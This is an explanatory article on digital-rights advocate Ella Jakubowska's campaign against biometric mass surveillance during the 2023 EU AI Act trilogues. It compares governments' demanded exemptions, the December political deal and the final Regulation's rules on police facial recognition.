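# Ella Jakubowska on the 2023 AI Act trilogues and the December political deal

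## Who is Ella Jakubowska, and what was being negotiated in 2023?

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed it on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament, which EU citizens elect, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then had to agree on a text. They negotiated through the second half of 2023 and reached a provisional agreement on 8 December. Police use of facial recognition in public places was among the last questions they settled, and Ella Jakubowska was a leading advocate of banning it.

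### Her post and the campaign

In 2023 Jakubowska was a senior policy adviser at European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of digital-rights organisations. She led its policy work on facial recognition and other biometrics, which are technologies that measure features of the body such as the face, eyes or gait. Her colleague Sarah Chander led on the AI Act as a whole and also worked on discrimination and migration technology. *European Parliament on AI Act* (2023), their joint article in Social Europe, describes these roles in its author notes. EDRi's public statements that summer broadly followed the same division, with Jakubowska speaking about cameras and faces and Chander about borders and the right to complain.

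EDRi (2024) announced Jakubowska's promotion to head of policy on 27 February 2024, less than three months after the political deal. EDRi's *Our Team* still lists her in that post.

She did much of her work on biometrics through Reclaim Your Face, a civil-society campaign for an EU ban on what it calls biometric mass surveillance, meaning the untargeted or arbitrarily targeted use of biometric data to watch people. The term does not appear in the Act. EDRi and its partners began the campaign in November 2020 and at first focused on challenging local and national uses of the technology, according to EDRi's *ReclaimYourFace activates the public and civil society to ban biometric mass surveillance* (2021). On 17 February 2021 they opened a European Citizens' Initiative, a formal petition to the Commission. The target was one million signatures from at least seven countries within a year, according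 to EDRi's *New ECI calls Europeans to stand together for a future* (2021).

Jakubowska was then a policy and campaigns officer. In an early campaign release that EUbusiness carried, she objected that the technology had "chilling effects on people's ability to live freely" and that it treated people as suspicious because of who they were or how they looked. Her profile at about:intel, a site on intelligence and surveillance policy, credits her with helping to drive the campaign, which seems right because a coalition led by EDRi ran it. By June 2023 the coalition had grown from 22 groups to about 80, with some 250,000 supporters, well short of the million signatures the petition had needed.

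### Live and retrospective identification

Remote biometric identification means identifying people at a distance by comparing their faces, or some other bodily feature, with a database. Suppose a camera films a woman crossing the concourse of a train station. If the police are using real-time identification, software converts her face into measurements, compares them with a watchlist as she walks, and alerts an officer if there is a match. The officer can stop her before she reaches the platform. To find the people on the list, the software has to measure everyone else in the concourse too.

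With retrospective identification, which the law calls "post" identification, the camera only records. Days or weeks later, an investigator takes the woman's face from the footage and searches a database for her name, or starts with her photograph and searches the stored footage for every place she appeared. Nobody stops her at the station, and she may never learn of the search, but the investigator can trace her movements and see whom she met. Using a face to unlock a phone differs because the phone only checks whether the face is its owner's.

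### The tiers of the Act

The Commission's proposal sorted AI systems by risk, and *Remote Biometric Identification and Emotion Recognition in the Context of Law Enforcement* (Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas, 2023) distinguishes four tiers in it. The law would ban some practices. It would allow high-risk systems if their makers and users met duties including risk management, data controls, technical documentation, record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity. A third tier would carry only transparency duties, such as telling people that a system was in use. All other systems would carry no new duties.

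Most police uses of AI fell into the high-risk tier, and some governments objected even to that. At a meeting of justice and interior ministers in June 2021, they suggested a separate law for police AI, arguing that the police already had their own EU data-protection rules. Too few other governments supported the idea, so police AI stayed in the Act.

The choice of tier would therefore determine whether the AI Act allowed police to use a biometric system. A ban would prohibit its use, while high-risk status would permit it subject to the duties above.

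### Three opening positions

Before the Commission published its draft, people already disagreed about facial recognition in public spaces. Some, including Reclaim Your Face and the Greens, wanted a general ban, while others thought it could improve public security under strict safeguards, according to European Law Blog's *Pre-Market Requirements, Prior Authorisation and Lex Specialis* (2021).

The Commission's answer was a ban with exceptions. Gross (2021), in *AI Act proposal*, a slide presentation for the member states, listed real-time identification by law enforcement among the prohibited practices. The draft nonetheless let the police use it in public spaces for three purposes:

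- searching for potential victims of crime, such as missing children;
- preventing a terrorist attack or a threat to someone's life or physical safety;
- finding or prosecuting a suspect in an offence that appears in the EU's law on the European Arrest Warrant and carries a sentence of at least three years.

A judge or an independent authority had to approve each use beforehand, or afterwards in an emergency. A system that qualified for an exception also had to meet the duties for high-risk systems. Retrospective identification by the police was classed as high-risk from the start, but not banned. The ban on real-time use did not apply to private companies acting for their own purposes, and Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas ask why the Commission appeared to trust companies more than the police.

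Jakubowska thought the exceptions in the Commission's draft defeated its restrictions on biometric surveillance. In EDRi's *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023), which appeared under the network's name with her signature at the end, she argued that the Commission had in effect published a blueprint for using the technology. Its draft, she said, would have permitted cameras on every street to look for people smuggling exotic plants. The example has a basis in law, since the arrest-warrant list includes trafficking in endangered plant species. But "every street" is an extrapolation, as the police would still have needed authorisation and an offence serious enough to carry a three-year sentence. Her better point is that even exceptions that sound narrow can lead to near-permanent surveillance, because there is always some missing child or terrorist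 threat. She cited the EU's data protection supervisor for the observation that police routinely use such cases to justify it. The supervisor and the board of national data-protection authorities had recommended a ban in June 2021, but the Commission did not change its draft.

The Council adopted its position unanimously on 6 December 2022. It kept the Commission's structure but added to the list of crimes any offence that national law punishes with at least five years in prison. Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas judge that this did not depart meaningfully from the Commission's text. Jakubowska wrote that the Council had gone further than the Commission, "expanding the exceptions and weakening the safeguards". She was right about the list of crimes, because the addition tied the exception to each country's criminal code as well as to a common European list. However, the Council tightened the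 draft in one respect by extending the rules to private bodies working on behalf of the police, which the Commission's definition had not covered.

Parliament took the opposite position on 14 June 2023, voting to ban real-time identification in public spaces with no exceptions, even for the police. It also voted to ban retrospective identification, except when the police had a judge's prior approval for a targeted search connected with a serious crime that had already taken place.

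Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas consider this position flawed, and their article clearly states the case for police use. They argue that Parliament's text would stop officers from using live identification to prevent a terrorist attack or find a missing child, and that having to wait for a judge before searching recorded footage could give a suspect time to escape. They support these points by reasoning about how investigations work and give no figures on how often the technology has helped. Jakubowska emphasized this lack of evidence in the wider debate, writing that the security industry's claims of greater safety came with "a total lack of public evidence", though her own case did not rest on measured results either.

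### Her response to Parliament's vote

The vote was a success for the campaign. In an EDRi press release that day, reproduced in EUbusiness' *EU Parliament calls for ban of public facial recognition* (2023), Jakubowska called it "the clearest signal yet" that Parliament had put people's right to live freely and with dignity in public spaces ahead of "private profits and false claims of 'security'".

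In the longer article, she counted five bans that would work against biometric mass surveillance. Two covered real-time and retrospective identification. Parliament had also banned biometric categorisation by sensitive traits such as skin colour or gender, and the use of emotion recognition (software that claims to infer feelings from biometric data) by police, border authorities, employers or schools. The fifth ban covered scraping images to build facial recognition databases, and she gave the company Clearview AI as the example. Biometric uses not covered by the bans became high-risk.

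Parliament adopted its position as a whole by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023). But members voted separately on several of the biometric provisions, after the centre-right European People's Party tried at the last minute to remove or dilute the bans on public facial recognition. The majorities on those votes ranged from 38 to 94 in a chamber of 705, which Jakubowska described as "neither a knife-edge, nor a landslide". Parliament's negotiators therefore entered the talks with a firm formal mandate, though a sizeable minority of members would have accepted weaker bans.

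Jakubowska also listed what Parliament had left undone. She had wanted a full ban on retrospective identification, which she thought could do as much harm as live identification. She found it incoherent to ban emotion recognition in some sectors as intrusive and pseudo-scientific but allow it in others. Members had also rejected a ban on automated behavioural surveillance in public, the kind of surveillance France was planning for the 2024 Olympics. Patrick Breyer's *Historic vote* (2023), a statement by a Pirate Party member of Parliament, gives the result of that vote as 277 to 306, a margin of 29, while Jakubowska gave the margin as 27. Because the Act covered only systems with an AI component, it could do little about the police and migration databases behind them.

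Chander instead criticised Parliament for not banning the use of AI to help push migrants back illegally at the border or to profile them in a discriminatory way. She warned of "a two-tiered AI regulation" that protected migrants less than everyone else. She also regretted that Parliament had refused to let public-interest organisations file complaints when a system broke the rules. In their joint article, the two women made these points but also praised the bans, and called the result "in many ways a win for fundamental rights".

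Looking ahead to the talks with the Council, Jakubowska wrote that "any exception to the ban will be like creating a mass surveillance roadmap". The Council, whose agreement was needed to pass the law, wanted a ban with exceptions, and several governments had already refused a full ban. Austria and Germany had openly disagreed with the Council's position, which gave her some hope, but almost any compromise that Parliament and the Council could realistically reach would fail her test.

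### The trilogues

Parliament and the Council settle most such differences in trilogues, closed negotiations in which the Commission assists. A few members negotiate for Parliament. The country that holds the Council's rotating presidency negotiates for the governments and returns to their ambassadors when it needs new instructions. Spain held the presidency from July 2023. Between the political meetings, officials draft possible compromises using a four-column table. Three columns show the positions of the Commission, Parliament and the Council, and the fourth shows the text on which the negotiators are converging.

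Outsiders mostly cannot see that fourth column while it is changing. ClientEarth, an environmental law organisation, complains that the public sees the opening positions and the outcome, but little in between except verbal updates from Parliament's lead negotiator. The EU's General Court ruled in *De Capitani v Parliament* (2018) that there is no general presumption in favour of withholding the four-column tables. The ruling helps people who request a particular document, but it did not make publication routine. Corporate Europe Observatory, a lobbying watchdog that had itself complained about the practice, reported that the European Ombudsman had called on Parliament to publish the tables proactively. Its campaigner Bram Vranken argued that secrecy in the AI Act talks favoured well-funded lobbyists.

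In a note to the ambassadors dated 17 October, the Spanish presidency summarised the first three rounds and its plans for the next two (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023). The Council classed the note as restricted.

| Trilogue (2023) | Main business |
|---|---|
| 14 June | Opening statements of priorities, immediately after Parliament's vote |
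| 18 July | Less controversial provisions; most of the chapter on supporting innovation |
| 2–3 October | More of the easier provisions; no agreement on how to classify high-risk systems or on the law's scope |
| 24 October | High-risk classification again; a search for common ground on the bans, law enforcement and national security |
| 6–8 December | The remaining disputes, including biometrics; provisional agreement |

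The presidency had deliberately postponed biometrics and law enforcement to "a later stage", to negotiate them together with the list of bans. This left the hardest questions about police surveillance to a final session that took more than 30 hours, as Henning reported for the German news site netzpolitik.org. He was working from an internal trilogue document that set out what the member states hoped to get.

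After the deal, the public still had to wait for the text. When Aleksander Mitka submitted an academic article on the Act, he noted that neither the content of the agreement nor the final version was publicly known. IAPP's *EU AI Act draft consolidated text leaked online* records that the wait ended with a leak in January 2024, when the journalist Luca Bertuzzi published the full 892-page, four-column table. Anyone who judged the agreement in December, including Jakubowska, had to rely on official summaries, leaked drafts and what negotiators chose to tell them.

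## What exemptions did governments seek, and how did she argue against them?

The governments wanted fewer bans than Parliament and looser rules for the police wherever a system stayed legal. In its note of 17 October to the Council of the EU's ambassadors, the Spanish presidency proposed that Parliament give up most of the bans it had added. Those systems would be classed as high-risk instead, and in return the governments might accept extra safeguards, such as monitoring at EU level. The presidency was already looking for a compromise, so the note probably understates what many governments wanted. Henning's *The Member States' Wish List* published in full the text that their side tabled in the final trilogue, which shows how much they still hoped to get in December.

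| Subject | Presidency's proposal, 17 October | Council text, final trilogue |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective identification | High-risk; authorisation (or only notification) for tracking a known person across several public places | High-risk; users notify two authorities that they have deployed a system |
| Emotion recognition | Limited ban covering police, borders, work and education, or a ban at work and in education only | Ban at work and in education only, with medical and safety exceptions |
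| Biometric categorisation | Ban for political opinions, religious beliefs and sexual orientation, unless directly linked to a crime or threat | Longer list of traits, including race; similar exception |
| Registration of police and migration systems | Limited public entry, or a non-public section | Non-public section with limited information |
| National security | Act leaves national powers intact, "in line with EU law" | Act leaves national powers intact, whichever body exercises them |

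### Police tools as high-risk systems

Parliament wanted a judge to approve every retrospective search. In October the presidency suggested that investigators should need no permission to identify an unknown person in footage of a particular crime, but should need approval from a judge or an independent authority to follow a known person through footage from several public places. Its alternative was for the police to notify a supervisory authority of each such use. The December text was weaker than either option, because the police would only have to report that they had deployed a system. They could then run any number of searches without further approval under the Act, although national law might still require a warrant.

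On categorisation, the governments moved some way towards Parliament by adding race and trade union membership to the list of protected traits. But they kept an exception for traits directly linked to a specific crime or threat, such as a religiously motivated hate crime. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025), an investigation based on more than 100 documents from the ambassadors' meetings, quotes a French paper of 24 November that gives an idea of what this meant in practice. France wanted to be able to search for a violent extremist or terrorist suspect by a badge or accessory that expressed a religious or political belief. To do this, the software would have to check other people for the same item.

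Governments also wanted to limit what outsiders could learn about police systems. In a second note to the Council of the EU's ambassadors, dated 24 November, the presidency proposed keeping almost all the law-enforcement exceptions. Police would not have to tell people when they used emotion recognition or categorisation on them. In an emergency, they could use a high-risk system before anyone had checked that it met the Act's requirements. Large EU databases for policing and migration would have until 2030 to comply.

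### Why national security was different

Those exceptions would loosen particular duties, whereas the national-security exemption would remove an activity from the whole Act, including its bans. The Commission's draft had exempted only military systems, and Parliament had left that provision unchanged. The Council added national security in 2022.

Under the Council's December text, police who wanted to run live facial recognition at a demonstration to find an armed robbery suspect would need a judge's authorisation and would have to show that the search was strictly necessary. Neither condition would apply if the government could treat the same operation as a matter of national security. The national security exemption also covered any type of body to which a state entrusted the task, so a police force or a private contractor could benefit from it as well as an intelligence service.

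The wording changed several times. The November draft protected national powers over "public security or national security", which could have covered much of ordinary policing. By the final trilogue, "public security" had been removed, but so had the October reference to EU law.

The Act did not define national security, which the Treaty on European Union makes the sole responsibility of each member state. A government would therefore decide initially whether an operation qualified. But in 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that a state cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. It described national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, which is much narrower than fighting crime. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told Maggiore and colleagues that the exemption conflicted with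 the court's rulings, under which private companies doing national-security work remain subject to EU law and states must justify relying on the exception.

If an operation did fall outside EU law, people could still challenge it in national courts under their constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights, and eventually in the European Court of Human Rights. Those courts could find a violation of privacy, but they would not be enforcing the AI Act's bans. The Dutch digital-rights lawyer Anton Ekker expects the exemptions to have little practical effect because so many national laws protect fundamental rights. Rosamunde van Brakel, a professor in Brussels, is less reassured, because oversight usually starts after the violation and the people affected are often in no position to complain. Her objection seems especially strong for covert surveillance, since people who do not know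 that the police scanned them cannot challenge it in court.

### The governments' case

The governments had a reasonable case, even without wanting cameras to track everyone. After a stabbing at a station, detectives may have hundreds of hours of footage to search for the suspect. Officers can already do this by eye, and software can do it faster. Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas had made a similar argument about the harm delay can cause. In October, the presidency described both categorisation and predictive policing, the use of software to estimate who may commit a crime, as important tools. In its November note, it wrote that the police "must be able to continue" to use AI "in their vital work".

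They also argued that bans were too crude. A judge can allow a search for a kidnapped child and refuse one for a shoplifter, whereas a total ban prevents both. For live identification, the Council's December text included prior approval by a judge, an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, and limits on the time, the place and the people sought. In an emergency the police could start first, but they would have to request approval within 48 hours and delete the results if the judge refused. The Commission could investigate misuse. Data-protection law already restricted the processing of sensitive traits, so a system the AI Act did not ban would still have faced some rules.

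A separate argument for an exemption was that if the treaties leave national security to the member states, an EU product-safety law is an odd place to regulate it. This supports some exemption, but it does not establish how wide the exemption should be or why ordinary police systems needed a secret register.

### Can the police search for one person without scanning everyone?

In *The EU wants to make facial recognition history*, a Euronews essay of 16 November 2023, Jakubowska responded to press reports that Parliament was considering "narrow" exceptions to its ban on live identification. One would allow searches for people suspected or convicted of serious crimes. She objected that the police could not run such a search without scanning everyone in the public space.

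This is correct as a description of live identification. Amnesty International (2023) had made the same point about a Serbian bill in January, arguing that even a search for a specific individual infringes the privacy of passers-by. The Council's text was consistent with it, since judges would have to consider the consequences for "all persons concerned". The disagreement is over how much a brief scan harms someone who is not on the watchlist. Jakubowska thought the harm lay in people having to look over their shoulder everywhere they went, and wrote that research had "proven" a severe chilling effect on democracies. She cited no study in the essay, and "proven" is a strong word for an effect that is hard to measure.

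Her second argument was that nobody had shown the technology to be necessary. She doubted that a "risky and unreliable technology" would help in an urgent situation, and accused the industry of asking lawmakers to take its word for it. The presidency's notes partly support her, because in them it called police tools important without giving any results. In its October note, it had suggested that governments report the number of people on each watchlist, the number affected by each search, and the system's success and error rates. By December the required reports covered only judges' decisions and the purpose and scope of each use, so the governments had dropped the figures that would best have tested their claim. This does not show that facial recognition doesn't work. Her case also doesn't depend on the technology being unreliable, because a perfectly accurate system would still scan everyone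 and would be better at tracking them.

She then rejected safeguards as a solution, saying "You cannot safeguard the violation of a fundamental human right." This assumes that scanning a crowd violates a right, which she needed to show. European human rights law allows governments to interfere with privacy if the interference has a legal basis and is necessary and proportionate, and courts consider safeguards when judging that. To justify a total ban, she had to show that scanning a crowd could never be proportionate. Amnesty came closer to showing this in its comments on Serbia, arguing that police need reasonable suspicion about a person to justify surveillance, and that a crowd scan by design includes people they have no reason to suspect.

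### The Serbian example

Jakubowska also argued that permitting even a small amount of biometric mass surveillance would open "the floodgates". As evidence, she wrote that the government of Serbia, a candidate for EU membership, had twice used the supposedly narrow exceptions in the Commission's draft to try to legalise thousands of Huawei cameras with facial recognition.

Serbia's interior minister withdrew the first of the two bills on 23 September 2021, according to EDRi's *Serbia withdraws a proposed Biometric Surveillance Bill following national and international pressure*. The government dropped the second at the end of 2022, according to EDRi's *Serbia* (2023). SHARE Foundation, EDRi's Serbian member, contributed both accounts, and neither mentions any borrowing from the AI Act.

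The second bill only partly supports her claim. It allowed the police to look for suspects and missing victims, two purposes that also appear in the Commission's draft. But SHARE Foundation's *What are the provisions of new policing draft laws* explains that the bill covered any offence the state prosecutes on its own initiative, a far wider group than the Commission's list. The police would also have collected everyone's biometric data without a court order and kept the photographs for 72 hours. So if Serbian officials took the exceptions from Brussels, they removed most of the limits.

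The draft Act cannot have caused the Belgrade camera project. SHARE had been fighting the cameras for two and a half years by September 2021, so the project began about two years before the Commission published its draft. Andrej Petrovski, SHARE's director of technology, told the broadcaster RFE/RL that the authorities "first bought the equipment and then tried to legalize it". The draft may have given officials useful language for defending the project, but EU law also helped the opponents. SHARE credits Serbia's data-protection law, modelled on the EU's, with enabling the national commissioner to reject the ministry's impact assessments twice.

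In its response to the December deal, *Position in relation to the post-trialogue version of the EU AI Act* (2023), SHARE Foundation called the exceptions "very limited, narrow" and treated the Act as a benchmark for Serbia. It still wanted biometric surveillance to remain banned there, because it did not trust Serbian courts and regulators to enforce the limits. This is probably a better argument than the one about floodgates, because an exception that is narrow in a country with strong courts can be very broad in one without them.

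Jakubowska predicted that exceptions would soon lead to biometric surveillance laws in all 27 EU countries. McConvey (2026), in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition*, reported on 1 October 2026 that Italy had started using live facial recognition amid a flurry of activity elsewhere in Europe. This is consistent with her prediction, but one deployment falls far short of laws in all 27 countries. Her essay also listed facial recognition already in use in Germany, Belgium, Austria, the Czech Republic and Italy. These examples show why she wanted a ban, but they are poor evidence that exceptions cause surveillance to spread, because the authorities were using the technology before the Act could permit it.

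### Trust, and a delay of one hour

Jakubowska's second Euronews essay, *EU governments' hypocrisy is on full display over dangerous police AI*, appeared on 4 December, two days before the final trilogue. She argued that governments were asking the public to trust them with facial recognition and predictive policing while refusing the rules that would earn that trust. She thought police and migration systems needed the most transparency.

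The secret register and the exemption from telling people about emotion recognition are good evidence for her argument. But she overstated it when she said that governments refused to follow "any rules" that would protect people, since they had accepted the high-risk duties for many police systems and the requirement of a judge's approval for live identification. Her description was almost literally true of the Act, though, where a government could invoke national security.

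She also pointed out that the Commission's original ban was easy to avoid. It would no longer apply, she wrote, if the police waited an hour before matching the faces, or if an administrative authority did the matching instead. The Commission's definition of "real-time" included "limited short delays" to prevent evasion, but it gave no number of minutes, so a court might have counted an hour as a short delay and applied the ban. She was still right about the gap, because a delay of a day would almost certainly have taken the search outside the ban. Under the Council's December text, the police would not have needed a judge's approval under the Act for such a search.

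Her comparison with the United States is weaker. She wrote that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 showed it was possible to include law enforcement and national-security agencies in AI rules. The order covered federal police agencies but left national-security systems to a separate memorandum. It could not bind the state and local forces that do most American policing, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The order is fair evidence that a government can write rules for its security agencies, but not that those agencies can work under "the same reasonable rules" as everyone else, which is what she wanted in Europe.

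### How many governments resisted?

Jakubowska wrote that "at least twenty-six" of the 27 governments were stonewalling Parliament, but didn't name them. The number has some basis in the formal record, since all 27 had adopted the Council's position in 2022, and their ambassadors approved a revised negotiating mandate on 1 December 2023, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve Presidency of EU Council's revised negotiating mandate*. But a government could approve a joint position without actively resisting Parliament. The Dutch organisation ALLAI noted that some governments seemed to accept the 2022 text only "in the spirit of compromise", and Jakubowska had earlier taken hope from Austria and Germany's open disagreement.

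The documents that Maggiore and colleagues obtained record the governments' positions in more detail. On 18 November 2022, France's representative told the other ambassadors that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria later supported the French position. At a meeting on 29 November 2023, Denmark's ambassador wanted any ban on emotion recognition to be proportionate and to apply only where there was a risk of discrimination. The Netherlands, Portugal and Slovakia took similar positions. Greece demanded that any ban exclude prisons and border zones, and several governments asked to add more crimes to the list of those that would justify live identification.

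The article names 19 governments that opposed at least one restriction. This broad resistance confirms Jakubowska's account of where the pressure came from, but it does not establish her figure of 26. The documents also show that the governments wanted different things. France cared most about national security and Greece about its borders, while Ireland spoke against a complete ban on predictive policing.

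### The coalition letters

Other organisations were lobbying at the same time. On 29 November, Amnesty International's *Council risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (2023), a letter to the governments' representatives, called for effective regulation of AI in policing, migration control and national security. On 8 December, during the final trilogue, 70 civil-society groups and 34 individual experts wrote to all three institutions, according to Amnesty's *NGOs and experts warn AI Act negotiators* (2023), a text that also appears as EuroMed Rights' *Open letter to EU AI Act negotiators* (2023). The signatories accused governments and security-industry lobbyists of pressing lawmakers to trade away rights, and urged the institutions to reject any attempt to legalise "dangerous and discriminatory police AI". These are the coalition's words, not Jakubowska's.

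## What did the December deal contain, and how did she judge it?

Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement shortly before midnight on 8 December 2023, after about 36 hours of talks over three days. Parliament gave up its total ban on live facial recognition by the police. In return, it got narrower exceptions than the governments had wanted, and it kept some of the other bans it had added in June.

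The negotiators had no finished text. Luca Bertuzzi, who covered the talks for the news site Euractiv, said in *Europe Advances Its AI Act* (Hendrix, 2023) that some articles did not yet have agreed wording. Some of his sources were too tired to remember details they had discussed perhaps twelve hours earlier.

### The deal as announced

The European Parliament's press release on the deal, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, lists bans on scraping facial images indiscriminately to build databases, on emotion recognition at work and in education, and on categorising people by traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation. Companies that broke a ban would face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover.

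Police could use live identification in public places only to search for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a "specific and present" terrorist threat, or to find a suspect in a listed crime. They would need a judge's approval beforehand. They could use retrospective identification only for a targeted search for someone convicted or suspected of a serious crime.

The Council of the EU described the same deal more loosely. Its *Artificial intelligence act* (2023) lists "genuine, present, or foreseeable" threats, such as terrorist attacks, as grounds for a live search and mentions no limit on retrospective searches. The final law is closer to the Council's description. According to the European Commission's *Recital 33*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the exceptions also cover missing persons and threats to life unrelated to terrorism.

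The Council defended the exceptions by repeating the presidency's November argument that the police needed AI for their work. In *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (2023), Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, called the exceptions few and well defined, and wrote, "We do not want any mass surveillance in Europe."

### Her first reactions

The next day, in EDRi's press release *EU AI Act* (2023), Jakubowska called the overall package on biometric surveillance and profiling "at best lukewarm" and said it was "hard to be excited" about a law that took steps to legalise live public facial recognition. In the same release, Chander called the deal "mostly a shell of the AI law Europe really needs". EDRi conceded in its summary that the exceptions for live identification were narrower than the governments had pushed for, but warned that they still opened a path to mass surveillance.

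She also told the Washington Post that "some human rights safeguards have been won", which Common Dreams' *EU Deal on AI Act Is 'Missed Opportunity' to Ban Mass Surveillance* (2023) repeats. The remark is consistent with "lukewarm", and the press release opened with much the same concession.

Her most detailed assessment was a thread on the social network Mastodon, also on 9 December, from an account that is almost certainly hers. The account name, "@ella", doesn't include a surname, but the author writes as a member of EDRi's staff who had spent years on the Reclaim Your Face campaign. In a later post, ella@eupolicy.social refers to "my time at EDRi", and EDRi has confirmed that Jakubowska led its advocacy on facial recognition.

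The thread covered ten subjects, and she was openly guessing about several. The table compares her reactions with Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the final AI Act.

| Subject | Her reaction on 9 December | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Live identification | Disappointed; doubted the limits would prevent widespread surveillance | Ban with exceptions (Article 5) |
| Approval after the fact | Hoped the deal had ruled it out | Allowed in emergencies; request within 24 hours (Article 5) |
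| Retrospective identification | Pleasantly surprised by the limit to serious crimes | Covers any criminal offence (Article 26) |
| Biometric categorisation | Feared loopholes | Ban with an exception for police (Article 5) |
| Emotion recognition | Welcomed the ban at work and in education; assumed police use would be high-risk | As she assumed, with medical and safety exceptions (Article 5, Annex III) |
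| Face scraping | Welcomed the ban; asked why it covered only faces | Covers only facial images (Article 5) |
| Public registration | Suspected the worst | Non-public section for police and migration systems (Article 49) |
| Other biometric identification | Suspected that some systems would escape high-risk status | High-risk if remote, or if used in migration and border control (Annex III) |
| National security | Feared a way around the bans | Exempt from the whole Act (Article 2) |
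| Exports | Disappointed that companies could sell banned systems abroad | No export ban (Article 2) |

### Live searches and late approval

Her doubt about the exceptions for live identification was a prediction about how police would behave, so the legal text alone cannot show whether she was right. The Act does require a country to pass its own law permitting live identification before police can use it, and they may use it only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically looking for.

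She was too hopeful that police would always need a judge's approval first. Parliament's lead negotiators had seemed to suggest at their press conference that police could never seek it afterwards, and Parliament mentioned only prior approval in its announcement. Without such a rule, she wrote, governments would have "a blank cheque" to ignore the limits for 48 hours. Article 5 lets police start first in a justified emergency, but they must request approval within 24 hours, rather than the 48 in the Council's December text. If the judge refuses, they must stop and delete the data, including what the cameras captured, according to the copy of recital 35 published by DATUREX, a German data-protection firm. "Blank cheque" therefore overstates the problem, although deleting the data cannot undo the scan.

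### Which crimes can justify a live search?

The number of offence categories changed several times during the negotiations:

- 32 in the Commission's draft, which used the whole European Arrest Warrant list;
- 16 in the presidency's October note;
- 19 in the Council's text for the final trilogue;
- 16 in the Act, as European Commission's *Annex II* shows.

The final list is therefore half as long as the Commission's. The 16 dropped categories include fraud, corruption, money laundering, computer crime and trafficking in stolen vehicles. Under the Commission's draft, an offence qualified only if its maximum sentence in national law was at least three years in prison. The final Act raised this to four years. A November draft had set it at five, according to Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade off for prohibitions*.

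Suppose the police want to use live identification to find a fraud suspect in a country where fraud carries up to five years in prison. The Commission's draft would have allowed the search, because fraud was on its list of offences and five years exceeded the minimum of three. The Council's 2022 position would also have allowed it. The final Act does not, however long the sentence, because fraud is no longer on the list. All three texts would have permitted a search for an armed robbery suspect if the crime carried up to ten years.

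The count is only a rough measure of how narrow the exception is. One entry combines murder with grievous bodily injury, and another covers every crime within the jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court. "Environmental crime" also stayed on the list, so Jakubowska's smuggler of exotic plants could still qualify if national law treated the smuggling as an environmental crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years. The list doesn't apply when the police are searching for a missing person or trying to prevent an attack.

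### Categorisation, emotion recognition and scraping

Jakubowska was right to distrust the ban on biometric categorisation. She wrote that negotiators were advertising a full ban on sorting people by sensitive characteristics "like race and gender", but feared that its wording would leave big loopholes. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* bans systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The list does not include gender, and the ban exempts labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric data and "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement".

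That last exception could be very wide. According to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II*, the Commission's guidelines also exempt the sorting of lawfully acquired datasets for law enforcement from the ban. Police may therefore be able to filter camera footage by skin colour without breaching Article 5. They would still have to comply with data-protection and anti-discrimination law, so the exception does not generally permit them to profile people by race.

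She guessed correctly about emotion recognition. The Act bans it at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and classes other uses as high-risk. She again thought a partial ban incoherent, and this one left out people facing the police or border guards, who have more to lose from a wrong result. Recital 44 of the Act supports her, because it expresses serious concerns about the scientific basis for inferring emotions, and those concerns apply equally to police use. Her statement that the technology was "based in eugenics" is harder to defend. Modern emotion recognition draws mainly on psychological research into facial expressions, and she gave no evidence linking it to eugenics.

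Jakubowska called the ban on scraping a win. Data-protection authorities had already said that EU law did not permit the mass scraping of faces, and the ban would strengthen their position. She was also right that the ban was limited, since a company that scraped voice recordings to build an identification database would not breach this ban.

### What the negotiators had not mentioned

Jakubowska had almost no information about registration or the high-risk list, and she took the negotiators' silence as a bad sign. Other campaigners had similar concerns. In the European AI & Society Fund's *European Civil Society on the AI Act deal*, the digital-rights group Access Now urged people to check the national-security exemption, transparency for police and migration authorities, and the list of high-risk systems once the text was public.

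Her suspicion about registration was correct. Bertuzzi told Hendrix that police and migration authorities would use a non-public section of the EU database, and Article 49 confirms this. Regulators can see the entries, but journalists and campaigners cannot. EDRi had listed "some level of public transparency" among the deal's safeguards. The deal does provide this for many other high-risk systems, but not for the ones that concerned her most.

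She was only partly right about the high-risk list. EDRi had wanted every biometric identification system to be at least high-risk, mainly to protect migrants, and she gave hand-held scanners as an example. The Act's general entry for biometrics covers only remote identification, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines as identifying people "without their active involvement". A scanner that someone has to look into or touch would probably not qualify. However, a separate entry in Annex III covers AI for identifying people in migration, asylum and border control, except for checking travel documents, so border guards' scanners can be high-risk. The remaining gap is in ordinary policing, where an officer might scan someone during a street check.

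### National security and exports

The national-security exemption was as broad as she feared, and more explicit than the announcement had suggested. The Council of the EU had announced that the Act would leave national-security powers alone and would not apply to systems used exclusively for military or defence purposes. The final Article 2 adds national security to those purposes. The exemption still covers only systems used "exclusively" for them, so a police force that also uses national-security cameras to look for robbers has to follow the Act for that use.

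Jakubowska predicted that countries such as France would invoke national security to use systems that the Act bans. This will be difficult to check, because a government that relied on the exemption would not have to register the system or report on its use under the Act.

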